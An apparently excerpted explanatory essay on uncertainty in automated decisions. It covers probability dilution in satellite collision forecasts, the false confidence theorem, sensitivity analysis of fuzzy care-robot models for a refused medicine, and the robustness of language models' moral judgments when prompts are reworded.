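Independent errors roughly average out over many cases, and people sometimes use this to defend automated systems. If the hospital monitors 1,000 patients like the woman, the error in their average risk is only about 0.003 by the first-order formula, so the hospital can budget well for the year. But this averaging doesn't help the patients who wrongly go without a nurse, because they gain nothing from the visits that others didn't need.

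Errors that a whole group shares do not average out even in the total, however many patients the software monitors. Suppose $b$ is really 0.4 and 1,000 patients have a true score of 4. The software predicts that 269 of them will come to harm, but the expected number is 198, and it sends a nurse to all 1,000 although their real risk is below the threshold.

The shared error may also affect only some patients. If the device reads 0.5 too low on people with a certain heart condition, the hospital will refuse a nurse to everyone with that condition whose true score is between 3.80 and 4.30, while giving one to other patients with the same true scores. If the condition is rare, overall accuracy may hardly change. Robodebt's assumption of equal pay was this kind of error, because it overcharged everyone who had the same pattern of work as the woman in the first example.

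### When worse data make a collision look less likely

In the cases so far, a larger error has made the decision look less certain, but in satellite collision forecasts it can make a dangerous situation look safe. A collision in orbit creates debris that can destroy other satellites, so operators forecast close approaches and move a satellite if the computed probability of collision is high enough.

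Let $d$ be the estimated distance between two objects at their closest approach and $R$ their combined radius, so that they collide if the true distance is less than $R$. Operators usually treat the true position as normally distributed around the estimated one. In the simplest case, the standard deviation $s$ is the same in every direction of the plane in which they measure the miss. If $R$ is small compared with $s$, the probability of collision is roughly the area of a disc of radius $R$ multiplied by the density of the distribution there:

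$$P \approx \pi R^2 \times \frac{1}{2\pi s^2}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2} = \frac{R^2}{2s^2}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2}$$

To find where $P$ is largest, take its logarithm and set the slope with respect to $s$ to zero:

$$\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial s} = -\frac{2}{s} + \frac{d^2}{s^3} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Below this point, a larger error raises the probability because it makes a true distance near zero more plausible. Above it, the exponential approaches 1 as the error grows, and the shrinking factor $R^2/2s^2$ brings the probability down towards zero.

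Suppose two orbiting objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) reports that operators typically act when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000.

| Tracking error $s$ | Computed probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | About 1 in 150,000 | None |
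| 141 metres | About 1 in 1,100 | Move the satellite |
| 1,000 metres | About 1 in 20,000 | None |

The first and last rows lead to the same action for different reasons. With an error of 50 metres, the operator has good evidence that the objects will miss each other, whereas with an error of 1,000 metres she has almost no evidence about where they are. Specialists call the fall in the last row probability dilution. Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's collision forecasts, compare it to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

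Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that worse tracking data can make a satellite collision look less likely because the analysis treats ignorance as if it were chance. If two satellites are certain to collide unless one fires a faulty thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely because it spreads out the positions the satellite could reach. Worse tracking data has the same mathematical effect on the calculation, but it spreads out only the operator's estimate of the position, and the satellite stays on course to collide.

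They also worked out how often an operator would detect a real collision. Suppose two satellites are heading for a direct hit. The estimated distance then differs from zero only because of tracking errors, and for normal errors the factor $e^{-d^2/2s^2}$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that $P$ exceeds an alarm threshold $T$ is therefore

$$1 - \frac{2Ts^2}{R^2}$$

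or zero if this is negative. NASA's analysts treated a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. At that threshold, Balch and colleagues calculated, the operator would detect 91.2 per cent of direct hits if the error were 10 times the combined radius and 64.8 per cent if it were 20 times. Above about 34 times she would detect none, because even an estimated distance of zero would give a probability below the threshold. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that point comes at an error of roughly 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are usual.

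Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, applied the same formula to real tracking records from 2021 to 2024, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day ahead. On average across the tracking errors and object sizes in those records, the standard method would have detected a direct hit 71 per cent of the time for the Terra satellite, 70 per cent for NOAA 20 and only 39 per cent for a third mission. These rates are calculated because real collisions are far too rare to count. The calculation assumes that operators know the size of their tracking errors, and detection could be worse if they don't.

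### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that dilution is one case of a more general problem. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown quantity, provided the density has no infinite peaks. For any high probability, such as 99.9 per cent, and any high frequency, such as 99 per cent, there is a false claim about the quantity to which the method will assign at least that probability at least that often.

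To illustrate the proof, suppose the woman at home has a true score of exactly 4. The claim that her score is *not* within 0.001 of 4 is then false. A normal density with a standard deviation of 1 never exceeds 0.4, so an interval 0.002 wide contains at most 0.08 per cent of the probability. Whatever the device reads, the simulation will therefore give the false claim a probability of at least 99.92 per cent.

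Balch and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that probabilities must add up to 1, which Manchingal and colleagues also criticised. Under this rule, an operator who has little belief in a collision because her data are poor must believe strongly in a miss. Balch and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a method may assign 99 per cent belief to a false claim no more than 1 per cent of the time. Confidence regions, which are sets of values built to contain the true value with a stated frequency, meet this standard if the operator assigns belief only to claims that are true for every value in the region. She can then have little belief both in a collision and in a miss.

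False confidence can matter in practice because people act on the kind of claim the theorem describes. Satellite operators, for example, act on the claim "these satellites will not collide", which covers every possible position except a small disc. Whether a score is within 0.001 of 4 is a question of the same form, but nobody bases decisions on it, so examples like this make the theorem look trivial. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of claims afflicted with false confidence is in a sense obvious, and that statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously for this reason. But an analyst may not know in advance where false confidence will matter in practice, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) makes this a central argument for avoiding additive probabilities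 altogether.

Martin has since identified some of the false claims to which the usual calculation tends to give too much probability. These are claims that the truth lies outside a convex region (one without dents or holes, such as a disc) when it is actually on the region's curved edge. In one of his examples, the true distance from a fixed point is 1, and the false claim is that it is greater than 1. With errors of standard deviation 1 in two dimensions, the calculation always gives this claim a probability of more than 60 per cent.

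Simple one-sided claims are safer. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) gives a general condition under which a claim is free of the problem, and Martin describes the safe claims as basically the linear ones. The claim that the woman's score is below 3.80 is linear, so the problem doesn't arise if only her score is uncertain. If $b$ is uncertain too, the combinations of score and $b$ that put her above the threshold form a convex region, and the calculation is slightly biased towards leaving her without a nurse. Suppose her true risk is exactly 0.25, and the errors in the score and in $b$ are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Over many repetitions, the simulation would put the probability that she is below the threshold at about 54 per cent on average, whereas a method without this bias would put it at 50.

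When the danger zone is narrow, less accurate data can lead to a less cautious decision. Suppose a drug is harmful only to patients whose score is between 3.9 and 4.1, and a doctor withholds it if the chance that a patient is in that range is above 5 per cent. For a reading of exactly 4, a device with a standard deviation of 1 gives a chance of 8 per cent, and the doctor withholds the drug. A less accurate device with a standard deviation of 2 gives 4 per cent, and she prescribes it. Developers of medical systems with such danger zones should check how decisions change as the data become less accurate.

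### Is probability to blame?

Several statisticians accept that dilution is a real problem but reject the explanation for it. In *Space Oddity?*, Elkantassi and Davison (2021) argue that there is no paradox. In their model the true probability of collision is either 0 or 1, because the objects will either hit or miss. Operators compute only an estimate of this probability, and an estimate naturally changes with the quality of the data. But they agree that this estimate is often badly biased downwards. Errors in two dimensions tend to push an estimated position away from the centre, so the estimated squared distance is on average too large by the sum of the two error variances. They recommend estimating the miss distance directly, with an interval that contains the true value at a stated rate.

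They trace the usual calculation to a flat prior, which treats every position in the plane as equally likely before any tracking. Any disc around the satellite is negligible compared with the rest of an infinite plane, so the operator starts by assuming the other object is infinitely far away. The simulation of the woman's score used a milder version of this assumption.

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) defend confidence distributions. These look like ordinary probability distributions, but statisticians build them so that the intervals read from them contain the true value as often as stated. In the paper's simulation, two satellites collided if they came within 2.00 units of each other, and the true distance was 1.99, so they were on course to collide. The simulation generated 100,000 data sets for each level of noise. As the noise increased,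 a Bayesian method with a flat prior assigned a higher and higher probability to a miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95 per cent confidence to a miss in only about 5 per cent of the data sets.

In one of their examples, the true distance was 1.99, the estimated distance was 5.00 and the standard deviation of the noise was 2.50. The confidence distribution had a median of 4.29, closer to the true distance than the estimate was, while the flat-prior method moved the median further away, to 5.61. The 90 per cent interval from the flat-prior method ran from 2.01 to 9.57 and just excluded the collision, while the interval from the confidence distribution ran from 0 to 8.63.

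This is a good answer to the satellite problem, but it does not refute the theorem. Cunen and colleagues claim immunity only for statements about intervals, but the false claim about the woman's score concerns everything outside a narrow interval. They also warn that combining the confidence distributions for the two coordinates does not give the one for the distance, which the statistician has to build directly. This requirement limits ordinary simulation, which is appealing because a programmer can describe the inputs once and then calculate anything from them.

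A Bayesian could instead reply that if the prior matched how often objects really pass at each distance, the computed probabilities would be correct on average, even with poor data. This is true, but Balch and colleagues asked a different question. If a million close approaches were tracked so badly that each had a computed collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and ten of them ended in collisions, the probabilities would match the actual frequency. Yet an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have missed all ten. A system that has to prevent harm needs probabilities that match the frequencies, and it also needs to detect enough of the real emergencies.

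The right prior is also hard to find. When Morris and colleagues tried to estimate one from the Hubble Space Telescope's records, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own work. Most of the data come from distant passes, but the estimate has to be most accurate for very close passes, for which there are hardly any data.

### What safer methods cost

Satellite operators could avoid most undetected collisions by moving a satellite whenever the data don't rule out a collision. Balch and colleagues suggest drawing a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and moving one if the two regions overlap. In their example, each region contains the true position about 99.9 per cent of the time. They add the two failure rates, which doesn't require the errors to be independent, and conclude that at most 0.227 per cent of close approaches would end in an undetected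 collision. This limit assumes that the tracking errors are unbiased and normally distributed.

A rule based on overlapping regions leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues tested several rules on about 11,000 close approaches by 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. One day ahead, the standard rule would have required 33 manoeuvres and the rule based on overlapping regions 335. A third rule, which would have required 75, replaces a diluted probability with the highest value it could have had with better tracking. In the formula above, that value is $R^2/(e\,d^2)$. For the objects in the table, this rule would raise the computed probability from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,100, and the operator would act.

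They conclude that a low probability from poor data is not evidence of safety, but that it doesn't oblige an operator to move the spacecraft, because manoeuvres use fuel, interrupt the mission and can go wrong. They add that about 95 per cent of potentially fatal debris is too small to track, so operators already accept far greater risks than those that dilution hides. This last argument is weaker than the others, because being unable to avoid most of a risk doesn't justify ignoring the avoidable part. NASA has kept the computed probability as its standard measure, though its *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) acknowledges problems with the calculation.

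A less drastic solution may be enough. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, examined NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023. For spacecraft at 600 to 800 kilometres, dilution could have changed the decision one day ahead about once a year per spacecraft, roughly as often as the standard rule raised an alarm. Acting on every overlap would have meant 78 alarms a year. At 350 to 500 kilometres, where drag makes orbits harder to predict, there were about 3.5 diluted cases, 8 standard alarms and 247 overlaps. Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle the diluted cases in the higher orbits as exceptions. A person could examine one extra case a year, and would often have time to request more tracking before deciding.

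## Which uncertain quantity decides the outcome: a care robot and a refused medicine

Propagation shows how far a result could be wrong, but not which unknown quantity is mostly responsible. Developers need to know this too, because they can rarely gather better evidence about everything. Sensitivity analysis finds which inputs and parameters account for most of the variation in an output. Researchers in Italy have applied it to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. They printed their rules and numbers in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculations, but some of the repeated calculations give different results.

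### Two ways to measure influence

The simplest method changes one quantity at a time and keeps the others at their usual values. Suppose a risk score is the size of a possible harm, either 20 or 80, multiplied by a certainty of either 0.2 or 1. With a harm of 20 and a certainty of 0.2, the score is 4. Raising only the harm adds 12, and raising only the certainty adds 16. Raising both brings the score to 80, an increase of 76, whereas the separate increases sum to only 28. One-at-a-time analysis misses this interaction, and its results also depend on the starting point.

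Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying everything at once. They divide the variance of the output $Y$ among the inputs. The first-order index of an input $X_i$ is the share it accounts for on its own:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

The analyst calculates the index by averaging the score over the other inputs for each value of $X_i$, then dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance. If the four combinations in the example are equally likely, the scores are 4, 16, 20 and 80, with a variance of 868. The average score is 12 when the harm is 20 and 48 when it is 80. These averages have a variance of 324, so the index for harm is 324/868, or 0.37. The averages for certainty are 10 and 50, which gives an index of 0.46.

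The remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction. An input's total index includes all its interactions, so it is 0.54 for harm and 0.63 for certainty. These totals sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

All these figures depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If the certainty could only be 0.55 or 0.65, its first-order index would fall from 0.46 to 0.02, even with the same scoring formula.

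### From a refusal to an action

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) consider a robot that brings a competent adult her medicine, which she refuses. The robot can accept her decision, try again later or try again at once. Accepting respects her autonomy but may leave her untreated.

Their model takes two readings, the severity of her condition and her mental state, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Membership functions turn the first reading into degrees of low, medium and high severity, and the second into degrees of bad, average and good mental state. Rules then assign each combination a low, medium or high risk of physical harm. The robot accepts her refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium and tries again now if it is high.

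| Severity | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try later | Try now |
| High | Try later | Try now | Try now |

Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the experts believe the rule. The software calculates the degree of a conclusion by taking the smallest degree among conditions joined by "and", or the largest among conditions joined by "or", and multiplying it by the rule's certainty factor. The factors are 0.8 for rules that conclude low risk, 0.7 for medium and 0.9 for high. The rules that turn low, medium and high risk into actions have the same factors.

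Take an invented patient whose severity is fully high and whose mental state is good to degree 0.6 and average to degree 0.4. The rule for high severity and a good mental state supports trying later, while the rule for high severity and an average one supports trying now:

$$\text{later: } 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.294 \qquad \text{now: } 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.324$$

If the robot takes the action with the higher degree, the certainty factors determine what it does for this patient. It tries again at once, but it would have waited if the certainty factors were equal, because her mental state is closer to good than to average.

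Experts set these factors by hand. A factor of 0.9 is not a probability, because the model does not require a rule with that factor to be right nine times in ten. It is therefore hard to say what evidence would show that the factor should be 0.8 instead.

The person affected can set some of these numbers. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) describes a robot that opens a user's curtains on request unless she is undressed. She decides how far each garment counts towards being dressed, for example 0.4 for a T-shirt and 0.5 for a skirt, and sets a threshold of 0.8. Wearing both gives 0.9, so the robot opens the curtains. If she had rated the T-shirt at 0.2, the robot would have kept them closed unless she was highly distressed. Her ratings may be as unsteady as the kidney judgements, but she has an obvious right to set them. An expert who sets the certainty factors for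 somebody else's refusal needs a better justification.

### Checking the rules with a Petri net

Dyoub and Lisi checked their rules with a Petri net, a diagram for tracing which statements can follow from others. Circles (places) stand for statements such as "severity is high", and bars (transitions) stand for rules. A token in a place means that the place's statement holds. When all of a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule can fire and put a token on its conclusion. In a fuzzy Petri net, each token also has a degree of truth, and each transition has its rule's certainty factor.

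They first split their six rules into twelve simpler ones, each with a single combination of conditions, and drew a net with twelve places and twelve transitions. They then used its reachability graph, a map of every state the net can reach, to check for four kinds of fault, and found none. A rule base is incomplete if a rule needs a condition that nothing supplies or reaches a conclusion that nothing uses. It is inconsistent if the same facts lead to contradictory conclusions. Rules can also be circular or duplicate each other.

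Dyoub and Lisi (2026), in *fEDM+*, extended the check to ethical principles. They labelled each rule with one or two of the principles autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm). Every principle had at least one rule, and they reported that no autonomy rule could fire together with a nonmaleficence rule that led to an incompatible action.

Checks like these can find mistakes that are easy to miss in a long list of rules, but they examine only the rules' structure. If a programmer swapped "accept" and "try now" throughout, the robot would pester patients who have trivial complaints and leave gravely ill ones alone, but the net would have the same shape and pass all four checks.

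The result also goes out of date when somebody changes the rules. The experts Dyoub and Lisi consulted expected the robot to consider the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the first model left out. The revised model adds a third input for these consequences and several new rules. Under an old rule, the robot still accepts the refusal if the risk is low, but under a new one it tries again now if the long-term consequences are rated high.

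A patient who feels well but needs her tablets to prevent a stroke could trigger both rules. One rule is labelled autonomy and the other nonmaleficence, and Dyoub and Lisi had declared these two labels incompatible. They reported no second check of the revised net, which also contains the rule "if the risk is high, try now" twice, with certainty factors of 0.90 and 0.94.

### Three stakeholders and a risk of 63.1 per cent

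A net without structural faults may still recommend the wrong action. In 2025 Dyoub and Lisi compared their model with one set of expert expectations. In 2026 they used three sets, one each from a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each set states which action is acceptable at each level of risk, how the principles rank and how closely the robot's output must match those expectations.

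| | Patient advocate | Clinician | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle ranked first | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
| Accept | Risk below 50 per cent | Below 50 | Below 50 |
| Try later | 50 to 80 | 50 to just under 60 | 50 to 70 |
| Try now | Above 80 | 60 or more | Above 70 |
| Match required | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Match achieved | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

In the test case, the software combined the fuzzy risk levels into a figure of 63.1 per cent, and the robot recommended trying again at once. Dyoub and Lisi give no error range for this figure. The clinician would also have tried again at once, but the advocate and the board would have waited. The clinician's boundary is at 60 per cent, so if the true figure were four points lower, all three would have waited.

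Their comparison has an advantage over a single reference model because it shows that people disagree about the patient even when they agree on the risk. Their rule for combining the three views is more doubtful. It counts the model as valid if, for every input, the model is close enough to at least one stakeholder's expectations. A robot could therefore match the advocate's expectations for one patient and the clinician's for the next, and pass without following anyone's ethics consistently.

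The robot failed all three comparisons, including the clinician's, although it recommended the action she wanted. She required a match of 0.85, and the robot's was 0.81. Both scores in the table equal products of certainty factors. The rules leading to "try now" have two factors of 0.9, which multiply to 0.81, and the rules leading to "try later" have two of 0.7, which multiply to 0.49. If the scores arose in this way, they contain no information about the patient. The original rules, with factors of 0.9, could not have met the clinician's standard for any patient.

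Dyoub and Lisi suggested raising two certainty factors. The factor from high risk to "try now" would go from 0.9 to 0.95, and the one from medium risk to "try later" from 0.7 to 0.9. For the clinician, the product becomes 0.855 and just passes. But the change also affects other patients. For the invented patient, whose mental state was good to degree 0.6, the degrees become

$$\text{later: } 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.378 \qquad \text{now: } 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.342$$

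The robot would now wait, though nobody has learned anything new about her or about patients like her.

Revising a model after a disagreement can be right, for example if a clinician persuades the developers that a rule is more dependable than they thought. But a certainty factor is supposed to express confidence in a rule, and here the developers raised it because the output did not match. A match achieved this way is little evidence of how the model will perform on the next case. It would be better to set the factors first and then test them on cases that were not used to set them.

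Another test from the patient advocate describes a patient with low severity to degree 0.9, a good mental state to degree 0.8 and minor long-term consequences to degree 0.85. The advocate expects the degree of "accept" to be above 0.70. Dyoub and Lisi multiplied the lowest of the three degrees, 0.8, by the first rule's certainty factor, also 0.8, and got 0.64, which failed the test. They then raised the certainty factor to 0.9, got 0.72 and counted the test as passed.

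That calculation leaves out a step. The patient reaches "accept" through two rules, and by the paper's own method the result of the second must also be multiplied by its certainty factor, which is 0.88. A recalculation, which is not in the paper, gives

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.88 = 0.56 \qquad 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.88 = 0.63$$

The revised model still fails, and would pass only if the first rule's factor were above 0.99. A similar test in the 2025 version fails because the result, 0.64, is below the required 0.70. Including the second rule's factor of 0.8 lowers the result to 0.51.

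One of the ethics board's tests requires "try now" to exceed 0.75 when serious long-term consequences are true to degree 0.8. The rule multiplies 0.8 by a certainty factor of 0.94, which gives 0.752, so the robot passes. With a factor of 0.93 it would fail. Experts are unlikely to be able to tell a certainty of 0.94 from one of 0.93.

### Magnitude times certainty times weight

*ff4ERA* (2025), which Dyoub and Lisi wrote with Letteri, covers the same refusal but scores three risks separately. Each score is the risk's magnitude, from 0 to 100, multiplied by the certainty of the conclusion and by a weight for how much that kind of harm matters.

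| Risk | Magnitude | Certainty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

The researchers conclude that preventing physical harm should have priority. That is plausible for this patient, but their formula treats ignorance as if it reduced the risk. A magnitude of 78 multiplied by a certainty of 0.632 gives a score of 49 before weighting. If the robot had poorer evidence and the certainty fell to 0.3, the score would be 23. Her condition would be no better, but a robot that acted only above a fixed score might now accept her refusal. Poor tracking data similarly lowered computed collision probabilities.

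It is reasonable for a robot not to press a patient on weak evidence. But when the discount for weak evidence is built into the score, a possible grave harm about which the robot knows little can score the same as a mild harm that is certain. A doctor who saw only a score of 23 could not tell whether a test was needed.

In the autonomy score, the certainty of 0.648 is the certainty that the violation is *low*. Conclusive evidence for this would raise the certainty to 1 and the score from 4.57 to 7.05. The robot would then report a greater risk to her autonomy because there was stronger evidence that the risk was small.

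### What drives the score

The team used both kinds of sensitivity analysis on the score for physical harm. For the Sobol indices, they ran the model 6,144 times, varying the four readings of the patient's condition over the full scale from 1 to 10, the certainty from 0.5 to 1 and the weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Quantity | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mental state | 0.00 | 0.02 |
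| Blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Body temperature | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Certainty factor | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Weight | 0.16 | 0.19 |

According to the text of *ff4ERA*, the weight has the most influence, followed by the certainty factor, and together they explain more than 60 per cent of the variance. In the table, their first-order indices are the two largest but add up to only about 42 per cent, and severity has the largest total index. When a score is a product of independent quantities, each first-order index is proportional to the quantity's variance divided by its squared mean. Over the stated ranges, this ratio is 0.037 for the certainty factor and 0.025 for the weight, so the certainty factor must have the larger first-order index, contrary to the order given in the text.

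The researchers take the influence of the two expert-set numbers as validation, because it shows that the model behaves as they designed it to. This is reasonable but limited validation. The formula multiplies by both numbers, so if they had made no difference in the simulation, there would have been a programming error.

But the result can also be read as a warning, because the two numbers with the largest first-order indices have the least evidence behind them. A thermometer can be checked against a better thermometer, whereas the weight came from one assumed expert who compared three kinds of harm. The team made this assumption for simplicity, and a worked example needs some such assumption, but it means nobody knows how much a second expert's weight would have differed.

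For a particular patient the warning is more serious than the table suggests. The analysis varied her severity from 1 to 10, as if the robot knew nothing about her. When the robot has to decide, it already has her readings. If these are accurate, the certainty factor and the weight account for *all* the remaining variation in the formula. Over the ranges in the study, her score could then be anything from

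$$78 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 16 \quad \text{to} \quad 78 \times 1 \times 0.7 = 55$$

An analysis of the model that averages over all possible patients shows what makes their scores differ. To find out what could change the decision about this patient, a developer needs a separate analysis that varies only what is still unknown about her.

Asking more experts would help only if the model preserved their disagreement. Each expert's judgement is a fuzzy number with a lowest, middle and highest value, and the framework averages these across experts. Suppose one expert thinks physical harm and autonomy are equally important, scored (1, 1, 1), and another thinks physical harm is strongly more important, scored (4, 5, 6). Their average is (2.5, 3, 3.5). A single expert who thought physical harm moderately more important would score it (2, 3, 4). The average has the same middle value but a narrower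 range, even though the two experts disagree. Running the model once with each expert's judgement would show whether their disagreement affects the action.

The one-at-a-time analysis did find a fault. As severity rises from 1 to 10, the score for physical harm first dips and then climbs. Recalculating from the printed rules shows that the score falls from about 66 to 62 when severity rises from 3 to 4 and the other readings stay the same, so a sicker patient appears to be at less risk. This happens because the rule for medium risk starts to fire and pulls the combined result towards the middle. The researchers noticed the dip, explained it and suggested how to remove it. However, one of their five criteria for a sound model was that the score always rises with its inputs, and they later counted this criterion as satisfied.

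The same method can also make an important input look irrelevant. Under the main rule, physical harm is high if severity, blood pressure *or* temperature is high, and the software uses the strongest of the three beliefs. The belief that her temperature is high is 0.75 and the belief that her severity is high is 0.62, so lowering the severity belief to zero changes nothing. Severity still matters, because if the thermometer failed and the temperature belief dropped to zero, severity would determine the certainty and the score would fall from 26.8 to 22.2. The printed results show no change in this case either, which contradicts the formula.

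### Errors that the analysis did not reveal

Some of the numbers used in the sensitivity analysis were wrong. The corrections here are recalculations from the published sets and judgements, not results from the paper. *ff4ERA* defines medium severity as a triangular set (3, 5, 7), so membership rises from 0 at a severity of 3 to 1 at 5, then falls back to 0 at 7. The patient's severity is 8, so her membership should be 0, not the 0.15 listed in the table.

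Two other entries are wrong. A blood pressure of 7 should have degree 0 in the same set, but the table gives 1. A mental state of 6 should be high to degree 0.20, but the table gives 0.05. It gives the correct 0.20 for another input with the same reading and sets. With the correct degrees, the magnitude of physical harm is 82.5 instead of 78.

A mistake in the weights matters more. The expert judged physical harm moderately more important than autonomy, autonomy moderately more important than trust, and physical harm strongly more important than trust. The method takes the geometric mean of each row of comparisons. With the middle values, the mean for autonomy is

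$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 \times 3\right)^{1/3} = 1$$

but the paper has 1.15, and other means are wrong too. The correct weights are about 0.63 for physical harm, 0.26 for autonomy and 0.11 for trust. The score for autonomy then becomes 4.3 and the score for trust 3.7, so the two risks change places. A robot that used these scores to choose between protecting her autonomy and keeping her trust would have had its priorities reversed by an arithmetical slip.

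The researchers also checked whether the expert's comparisons were consistent. They calculated a consistency ratio of 0.69, far above the accepted limit of 0.10, and noted that the judgements might need revision, but used the weights anyway. The ratio was high because of another multiplication error. The correct figure is about 0.03, so the comparisons were consistent enough.

One sensitivity test contained evidence that the weights were wrong, but nobody seems to have compared its printed runs with the main result. The team added small random changes to the expert's comparisons 500 times and reported an average weight of 0.57 for physical harm, with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the five runs they printed, however, that weight is between 0.63 and 0.66, close to the correct value, and autonomy scores higher than trust every time.

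A reader can find such mistakes only because the model is simple and its developers published the details, which is a strong argument for this kind of system. Nobody could check a neural network's weights by hand. Even when the details are published, somebody independent has to repeat the arithmetic before a robot uses the model.

The model that chooses the action has had less testing than the risk score. Dyoub and Lisi leave a systematic study of its membership functions, certainty factors and input errors to future work, and say that such a study directly concerns reliability and safety. They also plan to compare the model's decisions with those of expert panels on realistic cases. Assadi and Inverardi conclude that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored".

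Even a thorough sensitivity analysis would cover only the quantities in the model. Dyoub and Lisi say the robot may be concerned about *why* the patient refuses, but none of their models has an input for her reason. One patient may refuse because the last tablet made her vomit, and another because she thinks she has already taken it. If their readings are the same, the robot will treat them identically, and no sensitivity index will reflect the difference. Finding the omission requires asking patients why they refuse.

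## Whether moral judgments by language models survive changes that should not matter

The care robot has no input for the patient's reason for refusing her medicine. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, could read that reason in her own words. But its advice may also depend on how she, or the nurse who reports the reason, phrases it. Researchers test for this by changing the text of a moral problem in ways that should not matter and counting how often the model's verdict changes.

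### Invariance and responsiveness

A model's moral verdict is invariant if it stays the same when morally irrelevant details change, and responsive if it adjusts to relevant changes. If a nurse types "pill" instead of "tablet", the model's advice should stay the same, but it may well need to change if she adds that the last tablet made the patient vomit.

A system that always answers "wait" is perfectly invariant and useless, so a good test has to measure both. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combine them in one score for a model that must either act or hold back. Stability $S$ is high if five paraphrases of a situation lead to the same rate of acting. Monotonicity $M$ is high if that rate moves in only one direction as the stakes rise, and decisiveness $D$ is high if the rate is far from one half. For $P$, the researchers add facts that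 make everyone involved prefer the same option. If the model picks that option in a share $c$ of the trials, then

$$P = 2c - 1 \qquad C = (S \times M \times D \times P)^{1/4}$$

with $P$ counted as zero if it is negative. A model that always waits scores 1 for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. But acting is the right option in half of the clear trials, so $c$ is 0.5, $P$ is 0 and the overall score $C$ is 0.

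### Renaming the options

Early tests of moral judgment in language models often used a single wording. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

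Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 50,000 dilemmas. They first got the same results, then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model chose (B) in almost all its valid answers, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

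Takemoto's program distributed the features unevenly between the two cases, so a model that ignored the content could seem to have preferences. Among the dilemmas that compared a larger group with a smaller one, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more lives by three to one. It would also have seemed to favour pets over humans, for the same reason.

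Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and put them to four open models in 16 formats, which differed in details such as labels, separators and a final question mark. Llama 2 7B never gave the same answer in all 16 formats. Mistral 7B did so for 0.01 per cent of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.28 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B for 12.61 per cent. This standard is demanding, because a model with an independent one-in-ten chance of changing its answer at each of the 15 changes of format would meet it on only 21 per cent of dilemmas.

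Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld". That is right for Llama 2 7B but too sweeping for the larger models, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several of the features when the data were balanced. Llama 3.1 70B's most consistent preferences across formats were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets, the two broad preferences that Takemoto had reported. All these models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

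### The same quarrel told differently

People who ask a language model for moral advice usually tell it a messy story about themselves. People on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole describe a quarrel and ask readers who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each one in 11 ways.

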